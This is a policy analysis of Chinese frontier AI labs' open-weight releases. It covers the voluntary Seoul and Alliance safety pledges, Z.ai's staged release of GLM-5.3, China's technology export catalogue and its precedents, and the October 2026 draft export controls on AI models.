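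DeepSeek's short-lived policy of December 2026 used a similar comparison, but its lowest tier depended on the best open model, so each release could make the next one easier to justify. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up in this way even if each release looks acceptable by itself. They tell developers to review the trend from time to time but set no limit on the total increase.

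The companion also doesn't say how much lower the thresholds for open models should be. It asks developers to make a "holistic judgment" and concedes that they will reach different conclusions about the same model. It leaves out loss of control and systemic risks because its contributors found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes them worse. This would exclude the fraud simulation, in which an open Chinese model did far more harm than any other.

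### Who follows it

The framework is a set of recommendations that no regulator enforces, so a developer that ignores a yellow result breaks no rule. Shanghai AI Lab could still have given it some force by showing that it follows the framework itself. But none of the 31 models in its two studies is one of its own Intern models, so the studies offer no evidence that the lab tests its models under the framework before publishing them. The lab could easily provide that evidence by including a zone result in the release notes of the next Intern model.

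The studies couldn't have delayed anyone else's release either, since the lab tested models that were already available. Tse and colleagues hold up one release as an example, that of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai staged, citing the model's potential for misuse. But that was in August, three months before the companion appeared, and the companion doesn't assign the model a zone. Z.ai may have drawn on Framework 2.0, which came out in July, but it is at least as likely that Z.ai worked out its own procedure and the companion then recommended it to others.

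Adoption elsewhere was slow to begin. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit, compared eight AI companies and listed safety frameworks for the five Western ones, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from another American group, lists twelve developers with such policies, including South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese ones. It may omit Shanghai AI Lab because the lab's framework is advice to developers in general more than a commitment about its own models. A Tsinghua University web page says that international AI safety institutions have adopted the lab's first study, Chen, Lu and colleagues' *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), but doesn't name any of them.

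By late 2026, two of the four startups that publish most of China's strongest models had accepted in principle that a model could be too dangerous to publish. Z.ai had co-written the companion, and DeepSeek had drafted tiers of its own before taking them down. Neither had included this principle in a published framework a year earlier. Neither has agreed to let anyone else decide when a model is too dangerous to publish.

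Kimi K3 shows how little the scheme would constrain a lab that wanted to publish quickly. In the British and American tests, K3 once completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network by itself, which is the kind of ability the PACEbench line is meant to detect. Those tests differ from PACEbench, so nobody can say whether K3 would have crossed the line, but a cautious evaluator might well have treated it as yellow. Moonshot sold access through an API for 11 days and then posted the weights. Tse and colleagues allow a lab to offer a yellow model through an API while it evaluates publication, and they set no minimum wait, so a yellow-zone release can look the same to outsiders as an ordinary commercial delay.

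The thresholds would matter more if the state adopted them. Chen Bing's three-tier proposal would require a security assessment for frontier models, and officials could borrow the tests, lines and zones that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab already has. In its present form, the lab's scheme would mostly slow releases, and it would require outright suspension only for models that reach a red line. Officials would first have to fix the biological threshold, which, read strictly, would hold back every open model in China, including those small enough to run on a laptop.

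## The 2024 safety commitments and later national guidance

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Z.ai promised not to deploy any model whose risks it couldn't keep within tolerable limits. That December it also signed a Chinese pledge with DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba and 13 other companies. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 more than two years after the Seoul summit. Both pledges are voluntary, and there is little sign that either has kept a Chinese model closed.

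### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024 with 16 signatories. Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) reports that Z.ai, then usually called Zhipu, was the only Chinese signatory, although the organisers had approached others. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that new members were added on 7 February 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Every signatory was supposed to have published a safety framework by that summit.

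The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Each company promises to assess a model before deploying it and to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be "intolerable". It must explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them. It then chooses safeguards and goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk to be below the thresholds. If no safeguards are good enough, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

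Whether a lab can publish a model's weights depends on how it estimates the remaining risk. The signatories agreed to consider foreseeable misuse, which for an open model includes the removal of its safeguards. The risk from a model could therefore be acceptable if the lab offers it through an API but not if people can download it. A lab that accepted this reasoning would withhold the weights of any model whose risks would be intolerable without safeguards, which is close to the test Tse and colleagues proposed in 2026.

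A lab could also reject it, because the Seoul text has no clause on open release. The text mentions weights only in promises to protect "unreleased" ones from theft, and those promises no longer apply once the lab publishes the weights. It also doesn't define "deploy", though it would be hard to argue that letting everyone run a model doesn't count.

The definition of a frontier model leaves a larger gap. The commitments apply only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". If this means the most advanced models at the time of release, a lab that trails American labs has promised very little. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, but newer American models were already well ahead, so Z.ai could argue that the commitments didn't apply to it. If it means the most advanced models of May 2024, the commitments apply to every recent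 Chinese flagship.

The signatories also agreed to take advice on thresholds from their home governments "as appropriate", and to share unpublished details with them. Z.ai's home government is China's, so Beijing could, without passing a law, help decide which of Z.ai's models pose intolerable risks.

### The Alliance's commitments

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance is a consortium guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), announced the Alliance's AI Safety Commitments in December 2024.

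AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists 17 signatories, some under the names of subsidiaries. They are Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance's cloud company Volcano Engine, Huawei, Ant Group, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, 360, 01.AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, MiniMax, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI company. Moonshot had signed neither these commitments nor the Seoul ones when it published Kimi K3, eleven days after the model's launch.

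| Commitment | What the companies promise | What it means for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| I. Risk management | Appoint a safety leader and team, set "realistic" risk baselines, and take "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" | The lab should take some precautions, but chooses them itself |
| II. Testing | Have experts attack the model before each release or update | The lab should test before publishing, but the areas named are ones like education, healthcare and finance, with no mention of weapons or hacking |
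| III. Data | Protect training data and users' data, and prevent unauthorised outputs | The lab can't prevent outputs from copies it doesn't run |
| IV. Infrastructure | Test the security of its systems and prepare for incidents | Little, since this concerns the lab's own hardware and software |
| V. Transparency | Describe the model's abilities, limits and risks | The lab should publish this information with the weights |
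| VI. Research | Study the risks of new uses such as agents and robots | No condition on release |

Commitment I includes an open-source clause, which the Seoul text lacks, but a lab can satisfy the clause while publishing almost anything. The lab could count a usage policy, a month of testing or a few extra refusals as an appropriate measure. It could also decide that keeping the weights private was the only appropriate measure.

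The Alliance's companies didn't promise to hold back a model that falls short of their baselines. Singer suggests red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted AI to boost the economy and wanted to reassure companies after its crackdown on the technology industry.

In July 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association, a government-backed group of research institutions, issued a revised version of the commitments. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on that month's World AI Conference, reports that the first five commitments stayed the same. In the sixth, companies promised to assess misuse in high-risk situations and prevent unspecified risks "in frontier fields". A new seventh commitment covered international cooperation. Five more companies had signed by then: Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An Xin. They mostly make phones, network equipment or security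 software, so their signatures did little to control frontier models.

### What the signatories have done

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had done so, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. None of the three Chinese signatories had. Inflection AI, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates hadn't either. IBM and Samsung had published documents on narrower subjects.

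A published framework does not guarantee that a company will withhold a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a red line. Some cited their competitors' actions. Chinese labs could easily make the same argument.

Compliance with the Alliance's commitments is harder to check. CAICT began collecting examples of what companies were doing in March 2025, and by July a website summarised 43 common practices. Concordia AI found them generic, with little detail about any particular company. Outsiders therefore can't use the site to learn how DeepSeek or MiniMax decides whether to publish a model.

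The labs also say little about dangerous abilities when they release models. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of tests for scheming, manipulation or autonomous AI research in the documents for DeepSeek V4, GLM-5 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. The labs may have run such tests without reporting them. In October 2026, the Russian news site SecurityLab reported in an article on Chinese AI that only nine of 857 releases had a public risk assessment before launch. Many of the others were probably small models or minor updates, but companies that promised to tell the public about risks could have published assessments for more than about 1 per cent of releases.

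DeepSeek has since done more, though it never signed the Seoul text. It commissioned Concordia's tests of V4 Pro and drafted its own release tiers, which it then took down. Moonshot, which signed neither pledge, removed hacking data from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Whether a lab signed is therefore a poor guide to whether it takes precautions.

### Z.ai's record

Z.ai is the best test of the Seoul commitments because it signed them at the start and publishes models close to the frontier. Its safety framework was due in February 2025. That November, the Future of Life Institute (2025) marked it as published and partly implemented, contradicting both METR and another of the institute's lists. Z.ai resolved the disagreement in its answers for the institute's 2026 index by choosing "No official Safety Framework published (yet)".

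Those answers predate GLM-5.3. Z.ai said it had commissioned no independent tests for dangerous abilities before releasing its most capable model. It had more than ten technical staff working on safety, mainly on immediate problems such as blocking attempts to get round the model's refusals.

Z.ai had tested how dangerous a model could become after further training, but only for deception and autonomy, not for hacking, biology or chemistry. OpenAI retrained its open gpt-oss models for biology and hacking to estimate the worst that others could do with them. This kind of test is the most relevant for a lab that publishes weights, because anyone with enough hardware can do the same training.

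Z.ai also reported that it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had successfully tested this. That ability is useful for its API and internal systems, but not for published weights.

Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 came closer to what the company had promised in Seoul. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* saw the delay as evidence that Chinese labs were managing the risks of open weights with more sophistication. The same article reports that Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights.

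Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". Z.ai clearly broke its Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. But even if the criticism is right, nobody can show that Z.ai broke its more important promise, not to deploy a model that is too dangerous, because it never said publicly what level of risk would be intolerable.

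Z.ai and Concordia published a companion on open weights in November 2026, 21 months after the deadline. It only partly fills the gap, because it doesn't commit Z.ai to thresholds of its own.

### National guidance and binding rules

China's national guidance on AI safety carries more official weight than the companies' pledges but is also voluntary, so a company can depart from it without breaking the law. A national standards committee issued the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024) summarises it as a set of principles and guidelines aimed mainly at the private sector. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. Regulators and standards bodies can draw on these frameworks when they write rules.

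The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the World AI Conference in July 2025, addresses open models more directly. It calls for an "open source compliance system" and "technical safety guidelines for open source communities". Both proposals imply that open release will continue and should be made safer. Concordia AI notes that the plan came from the conference rather than directly from the central government, and that it named no agency to carry it out.

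Some Chinese rules bind the labs. The Future of Life Institute cites the 2023 measures on generative AI services, which require providers to remove illegal content, retrain or adjust their models where necessary, and report incidents to the authorities. Separate rules on synthetic media require them to keep records and report harmful material. A lab can do most of this for its own service, but it can't remove content or keep records when someone else runs the model privately. The institute also points out that these rules don't directly address catastrophic risks.

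The legal scholars' tiers would bring dangerous capabilities into the law, but they are only a proposal. One reason to take the Alliance's vague text seriously is that, as Singer reports, its recommendations and a pledge from 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The deepfake rules took effect in 2023, about three years later. At the same pace, rules based on the December 2024 commitments would arrive around the end of 2027. Officials could then replace "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" with a list of required tests, or with a ban on publishing certain models.

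There is reason to doubt that the government will act quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks the government backs the China AI Safety and Development Association mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions, while its immediate priority at home is innovation. Requiring tests before release would fit that priority better than a general ban.

### Whether a pledge could close a model

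The Alliance's commitments can't explain why some labs withhold their best models. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance usually keep their flagships closed, while DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai usually publish theirs, though all seven signed the same text. The labs' commercial positions explain the difference much better.

A lab that wanted to close a model for commercial reasons could still cite the pledge. If Alibaba said it was withholding Qwen4-Max as an appropriate safety measure, nobody could use the pledge's text to refute the claim. The pledge might make such a decision less embarrassing, but Alibaba had been withholding Max models without that excuse since at least January 2025.

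*Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reports that Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, argued in July 2026 that AI security comes from openness rather than barriers. A month later, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. Because this went against its founder's stated preference, its safety explanation is more believable. The Seoul commitments probably weren't the main cause, since Z.ai had published earlier models under the same promise. The difference in August was that its model could build complete exploits.

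Z.ai's answers for the 2026 index suggest that its promises are more likely to matter by alerting the government to dangerous models. It said its written policy was to tell a regulator promptly if tests showed that a model exceeded its threshold for unacceptable risk, even if it didn't plan to release the model. It also said it could reach government contacts within 24 hours about dangers such as hacking and biology. If Z.ai follows this policy, officials will hear about a dangerous model before its weights are public and will have time to stop the release. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for leaving their plans for highly advanced AI to government guidance. A lab with that attitude would probably withhold a model if a ministry asked, regardless of which commitments it had signed.

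Z.ai hasn't published the threshold that would trigger the call to a regulator, so outsiders can't tell whether GLM-5.3 came near it. The pledges would look more like a real constraint if Z.ai published the threshold before testing its next model and then withheld the weights because the model exceeded it.

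## China's earlier restrictions on exporting leading technologies

Since 2020 China has restricted exports of recommendation algorithms and of technologies for rare-earth processing, battery materials and gallium extraction. In most of these cases it kept the know-how at home and went on selling the product. The commerce and science ministries list restricted technologies in the export catalogue, and in October 2026 they proposed adding large AI models. Exporting a restricted technology without a licence can lead to criminal charges, a more serious consequence than the embarrassment a lab risks by breaking a voluntary pledge.

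### How the catalogue works

Chinese companies may export most technology freely, though they have to register the contract. They need a licence to export restricted technology and may not export prohibited technology. A government catalogue lists only the restricted and prohibited technologies. Chinese ministries first issued it in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025, according to a ministry statement translated in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025). They usually publish a draft for comment first. Each entry names a technology and lists "control points", the methods it covers, so officials can tighten an existing entry by adding a control point.

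The Regulations on Technology Import and Export require an exporter of restricted technology to apply twice. Officials first have 30 working days to examine the technology and issue a letter of intent. The exporter needs this letter before starting substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer and signing a contract. Officials then have another 15 working days to check that the contract is genuine and issue the licence. The commerce ministry handed these decisions to provincial departments in 2007, according to *浅析我国的技术出口管理制度*, a 2020 analysis by the law firm Han Kun.

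Officials consider whether an export would harm national security, whether it fits industrial policy, and whether it helps the economy. They could therefore refuse a licence because they think a technology is too valuable to share, even if they see no security risk.

China's export licensing procedure is designed for sales, but a lab that posts model weights on Hugging Face has no buyer to negotiate with and no contract to submit. The regulations define an export as a transfer abroad through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and lawyers could argue about whether a free download is any of these.

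China also has a separate system for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Japan's trade promotion agency compares the two systems in *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* (JETRO, 2025).

| | Export catalogue | Dual-use controls |
|---|---|---|
| Main law | Foreign Trade Law | Export Control Law of 2020 |
| What it covers | Technology | Goods, technology and services |
| Who decides | Provincial commerce and science departments | The commerce ministry in Beijing |
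| What counts as an export | A transfer out of China | Also a transfer to a foreigner inside China |
| Time limit | 30 plus 15 working days | 45 working days, or none if the export would seriously affect national security |
| Fine for exporting without a licence | One to five times the illegal income | Five to ten times the illegal income, or 500,000 to 3 million yuan if that income is under 500,000 |

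The difference in fines could matter for open weights. A lab that gives a model away may have no illegal income, so even a fine of five times that income would be zero. Criminal charges or the loss of its trading rights would be a more serious threat. Under the dual-use rules, the lab would owe at least 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), which is still very little for a company that trains frontier models.

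The dual-use system is also more flexible. The ministry can impose temporary controls on items that aren't on its list. The regulations of October 2024 also let it control some foreign products that contain Chinese materials or were made with Chinese technology (Geopolitechs, 2024, *China's New Export Control Regulations*). JETRO interprets the rules to mean that a technology on the dual-use list no longer needs a catalogue licence as well.

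According to JETRO, neither the number of catalogue licences nor any penalty for breaking the rules is public. Outsiders can see what China restricts but have to infer from a few large deals how strictly it applies the restrictions.

### Recommendation algorithms and TikTok

In the summer of 2020, the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. On 28 August, the ministries issued their first revision of the catalogue in 12 years. They added "personalized recommendation technology based on data analysis" to the restricted class, according to *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog of Prohibited or Restricted Technology* (2020), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). TikTok uses this kind of technology to choose each viewer's next video.

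The next day the state news agency Xinhua quoted Cui Fan, a trade professor, as saying that this item and another on AI interfaces might cover ByteDance's technology. Caixin Global's *China fights back with potential spoiler for US TikTok takeover* (2020) reported that Cui advised the company to consider suspending substantive talks about a sale. CSET's translator thought Beijing could signal its disapproval by quoting a professor and still allow the sale later.

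The commerce ministry denied that it was targeting any company. Global Times' *China's tech export catalogue revision doesn't target any firms* notes that the ministry had published draft revisions in July 2018, long before the dispute over TikTok's sale. The revision changed 53 entries, most of which had nothing to do with TikTok. But the ministry had left the draft unfinished for 25 months and completed it during the negotiations, so the timing probably wasn't routine, although the revision as a whole probably was.

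China did not dominate recommendation technology worldwide. YouTube and Facebook had strong systems, so an American buyer could have built or bought a substitute, though perhaps not one as good. This case counts against the idea that China restricts exports of a technology only once it dominates the field.

The restriction gave Beijing a veto over any sale that included ByteDance's algorithm. ByteDance could still use the algorithm to serve Americans, because the restriction covered transfers of the technology and not access to the app. The dispute ended in January 2026, when ByteDance agreed to form a joint venture for TikTok's American business. FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, reports that ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent and would license the algorithm to the venture. Oracle and the investment firm Silver Lake took 15 per cent each.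 The venture retrains the algorithm on American data and keeps it in Oracle's cloud, according to Silver Lake.

*TikTok launches joint venture to maintain US operations* (So, 2026) reports that both governments approved the deal. Whether ByteDance also obtained a catalogue licence isn't public. Fortune (2026) says the arrangement looks a lot like one ByteDance proposed years earlier. Beijing's veto helped prevent an outright sale for more than five years before Beijing let the algorithm go abroad under a licence.

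### Rare-earth processing and magnets

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which are used in the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), and its share was similar in 2023.

In December 2023, about a year after publishing their draft of 30 December 2022, the ministries banned the export of technology for making rare-earth magnets. They had already banned the export of technology for extracting and separating the metals. Most of the draft loosened the catalogue. It would have removed 32 entries and added seven, cutting the total from 164 to 139. The ministries were therefore willing to free many older technologies while restricting a few in which China was far ahead.

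A company can't apply for a licence to export this technology because it is in the prohibited class. But foreign customers could still buy the metals and magnets. A carmaker that buys a magnet doesn't learn how to mass-produce one, so the ban protected Chinese manufacturers' sales.

China restricted the products later and for a different reason. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began to require dual-use licences for seven rare-earth elements, with officials deciding on each application separately. The licences soon became a subject of trade talks, and in June 2025 China agreed to approve applications that met its rules. The United States agreed to lift some of its own restrictions in return, as Cui explains in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*.

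### Battery cathodes and gallium

On 2 January 2025 the ministries proposed restricting exports of several technologies for making lithium iron phosphate and related materials, which battery makers use in the cathode, or positive electrode. They also proposed tighter export controls on technologies for extracting lithium and gallium, a metal used in advanced chips. At the time, China made nearly all of the world's lithium iron phosphate cathode material and nearly all of its newly produced gallium.

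The rule came into force on 15 July, just over six months later. The ministry said the battery technologies were increasingly used in sensitive fields, and that a restriction would balance development and security. In the same revision, it removed export controls on traditional Chinese architectural techniques, which had been prohibited.

The ministries classed the technology as restricted, so a Chinese battery company can still take its process to a factory in Europe if officials approve. It doesn't need a licence under the catalogue to export finished batteries or cathode material. The ministry promised to simplify its licensing, but it hasn't published figures, so nobody outside the government can say how many companies have received approval.

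China had already restricted gallium itself, introducing dual-use licences for the metal in 2023 and banning most gallium exports to the United States in 2024. Wang (2026), in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, reports that Beijing has suspended that ban until 27 January 2027. So China usually sells the product while restricting the technology for making it, but a trade dispute can lead it to withhold the product too.

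### The measures of October 2025

On 9 October 2025 the commerce ministry announced its widest export controls yet, using the dual-use system and without publishing a draft. They covered five more rare-earth elements, processing equipment, some lithium batteries, graphite materials for batteries, and very hard industrial materials such as certain diamonds. Some controls began at once, and the rest would have started in November and December.

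The ministry also claimed authority over products made abroad. A foreign manufacturer would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). The ministry would normally refuse licences for military uses and would decide case by case on advanced chips and on AI research with possible military applications.

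Another rule protected know-how by requiring Chinese citizens and companies to get permission before giving substantial help to rare-earth mining, refining or magnet production abroad, according to Freshfields' *China Intensifies Export Controls over Rare Earths and Related Technologies* (2025). Many of these technologies were already in the catalogue, but Cui points out that the dual-use rules added controls on sharing them with foreigners inside China.

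Ten days earlier, the United States had extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklists. Cui presents the Chinese measures, which included a similar ownership rule, as a response in kind. He advises the commerce ministry on trade policy, so he isn't neutral, but the timing supports his account.

China paused the measures for a year in November 2025, after Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The pause covers six notices, listed in Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026), but not the April 2025 licences for seven elements or the catalogue's ban on rare-earth technology. Beijing has therefore treated controls on products as negotiable,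 but has kept its older controls on know-how throughout.

| Technology and date of rule | China's position | Class | Time from draft to rule | Licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, August 2020 | Strong, but with American rivals | Restricted | About 25 months | Beijing approved the TikTok deal in 2026 |
| Rare-earth processing and magnets, December 2023 | Over 90 per cent of refining | Prohibited | About 12 months | Not available |
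| Battery cathodes and gallium extraction, July 2025 | Nearly all production | Restricted | About 6 months | No public figures |
| Rare earths and batteries, October 2025 | Over 90 per cent of rare-earth refining | Dual-use | No draft | Controls paused until 10 January 2027 |

If the ministries take as long over the AI items they proposed in October 2026 as they took over these catalogue revisions, the rule will come into force between April 2027 and November 2028. They could act almost immediately if they used the dual-use system instead, as they did in October 2025.

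### Controls on AI companies and their staff

In 2026 Beijing also began to restrict who could own Chinese AI companies and where their staff could go. The best-known case involves Manus, an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports. The startup behind it had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it laid off staff in China and became a Singapore company. Meta bought the startup that December for $2 billion.

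In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission ordered Meta to undo its completed purchase of Manus, which was no longer a Chinese company on paper. Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus by June, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal after Beijing block*, reports that in August Manus said it would operate independently again and delete some users' data from its months under Meta.

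The authorities also investigated whether Manus and other AI startups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws, according to The Straits Times. Han Kun noted in 2020 that the regulations did not make clear whether they applied only when a Chinese company transferred technology to a foreign one, or whenever technology developed in China left the country, whoever owned it. The broader reading would make it hard for a startup to avoid the catalogue's restrictions by registering in Singapore.

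In June, the government issued new rules on overseas investment that make that route even harder. *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Zhong Lun, explains that the catalogue now clearly applies to technology transferred as part of an investment. For example, a company that contributes technology in return for shares in a foreign business must follow the same rules as one that sells it. Investments involving sensitive technology or data face a national security review, and officials can order a company to stop an investment or dispose of its stake.

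The Straits Times has reported that China extended travel curbs to leading AI staff at private companies. In the commerce ministry's talks with labs in mid-2026, officials raised the possibility of limiting who could fund AI startups and making it a national security offence to steal or leak AI technology.

None of these measures prevents a lab from publishing weights. They protect what weights don't contain, such as training methods, data and experienced researchers. An engineer who leaves Moonshot for an American lab could help that lab train its next model, whereas someone who downloads Kimi gets only the finished model. So far, Beijing has tightened control over researchers and companies while allowing labs to release their models openly.

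The Manus case is also a poor guide to what officials could do about a published model, because nobody can take back published weights the way Meta could return the company months after the sale.

### Does China restrict what it leads in?

In *调整限制出口技术目录，势在必行*, the Chinese scholar Song Guoyou (2020) defended the 2020 revision of the catalogue, arguing that without state protection, companies might accept very low prices from foreign buyers for technologies in which China had a competitive advantage. By this reasoning, officials should object even more to a lab publishing its model weights, because it charges nothing for them.

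Experts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) similarly argue that, as China becomes an exporter of technology as well as an importer, it has to update the catalogue to stop core technologies from leaking out. A solar executive told the newspaper that the approach is to open up mature technologies and protect advanced ones. Under that approach, labs could keep releasing older models while the state restricted the newest.

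The rare-earth and battery cases fit this account well. But a sample of only restricted technologies will include many in which China leads, because those are the ones worth restricting. A fairer test would also count the technologies that China led in and didn't restrict. Chinese companies dominated the solar industry for years before the ministries proposed 12 new solar entries in October 2026, so leadership doesn't always lead to immediate restriction.

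China does not have to lead in a technology to restrict its export. The prohibited list in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023) begins with methods for breeding livestock, and the 2020 revision restricted software for marking exams. Disputes with Washington explain the timing of the TikTok and October 2025 measures better than any change in China's technical position. The precedents support the weaker claim that China is more likely to restrict a technology when it leads in it, foreigners have few alternatives, and a dispute gives officials a reason to act.

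### Why weights are different

Chinese AI models don't meet the first of those conditions, because the best American models are still well ahead in general ability. A foreign company that lost access to new Chinese weights could pay for a stronger American model or download Meta's Muse Spark Open. It would probably pay more or get a weaker open model, but it wouldn't have to shut down a production line.

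Replacing a physical product takes much longer than replacing an open model. If China supplies 90 of every 100 tonnes of a refined metal, producers elsewhere have to increase their output from 10 tonnes to 100 to replace it, which could take years of building mines and refineries. A single open model of the same quality could replace a Chinese one for everybody, since another copy costs almost nothing. Withholding weights therefore gives China little leverage unless its model is clearly better than every open alternative.

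Officials also can't use export licences to control the users of published model weights as they can with gallium buyers, because the weights can be copied. With gallium, officials can ask who will use a shipment and refuse the next one if the buyer breaks its promises.

China usually sells the product and keeps the know-how. For AI, that would mean selling access through an API and keeping the weights. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the October 2026 draft leaves API access outside the controls, which fits this pattern. In EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), consultant Alfredo Montufar-Helu sees a preference for keeping research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad. If officials count weights as know-how, the precedents suggest that China's best models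 will be closed.

But weights are partly know-how and partly product. A user can do much more with them than a buyer can do with a magnet, but they don't show how to train the next model. The rare-earth ban is a better precedent for restricting training methods, which engineers know and refine through long practice. Beijing could ban the export of these methods and still let labs publish finished models. The labs' detailed technical reports, which disclose some of the methods, would then be a more natural target than the weights.

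The recommendation algorithm is the closer precedent for model weights. Like weights, it is software that a company can copy in moments, and foreigners could use it through an app for years without having a copy. Beijing classified it as restricted, kept a veto over its transfer and eventually approved a licence. This makes a licensing requirement for frontier weights more likely than a complete ban.

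ByteDance negotiated with known investors, kept a stake and licensed the algorithm to one venture that would hold it in a known cloud. An open release is different in an important way because the developer can't control who receives the model or where it is held, so an export licence would have to cover the whole world.

Even a lenient licensing system could delay open releases if it kept the present timetable. The two reviews can take 45 working days, or about nine weeks, and Chinese labs now replace their flagship models every three or four months. A lab that applied on the day it opened its API might therefore have to withhold the weights for 50 to 70 per cent of the time before its next flagship. The ministries would need a much faster procedure for open models to keep waits close to the 11 days for Kimi K3.

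## The October 2026 draft export controls on AI models

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed to classify the country's largest and best AI models as restricted technology, which requires an export licence. They promised to grant the licence automatically to labs that publish their models openly. The draft would give officials legal power over the open release of these models but, for now, leave it almost as easy as before.

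### From the summer talks to Announcement No. 48

Reuters reported on 7 July that the commerce ministry had been talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* dates the start of these closed-door talks to June and adds that the state planning agency was also involved. Officials had not decided anything yet.

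On 21 July the Financial Times reported that the ministry was considering limits on downloads of model weights. According to *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), TechRepublic's summary of the report, the ministry had also consulted semiconductor companies, and the proposals extended to training data and chip designs. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3 six days later.

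The October draft is milder than those reports suggested. It does not restrict API access, although the summer talks had covered closed models too. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said that the ministries had listened to the main companies before publishing the draft. Those companies had good reason to object to limits on API sales. MiniMax, for example, earns most of its revenue outside mainland China. Their objections may have changed the draft, or officials may never have seriously intended to restrict API access.

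Announcement No. 48 proposes 40 additions to the export catalogue, 14 prohibited and 26 restricted. MOFCOM groups the 23 AI additions under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. They include methods for training large models, according to the financial news report *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (财联社, 2026). Global Times also lists design technology for AI chips with stacked components. The ministries therefore want to control both know-how, as they did with rare earths, and finished models.

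The spokesperson called the revision routine, said it wasn't aimed at any country, and promised that the ministries would remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced. That promise matters for AI because an exceptional model may become ordinary within a year.

### The registration duty already in force

The proposed bans and licences have no legal effect until the ministries adopt a revised catalogue. But the same announcement immediately required anyone exporting a technology on the draft list to register first on a ministry website. This requirement also covers exports that were already under way on 16 October.

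MOFCOM names three kinds of export that need registration: transferring ownership of a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and letting a foreign owner or controller take it over. The ministry can add others by notice. Open release fits best under licensing, because the MIT License gives users everywhere permission to run and change a model.

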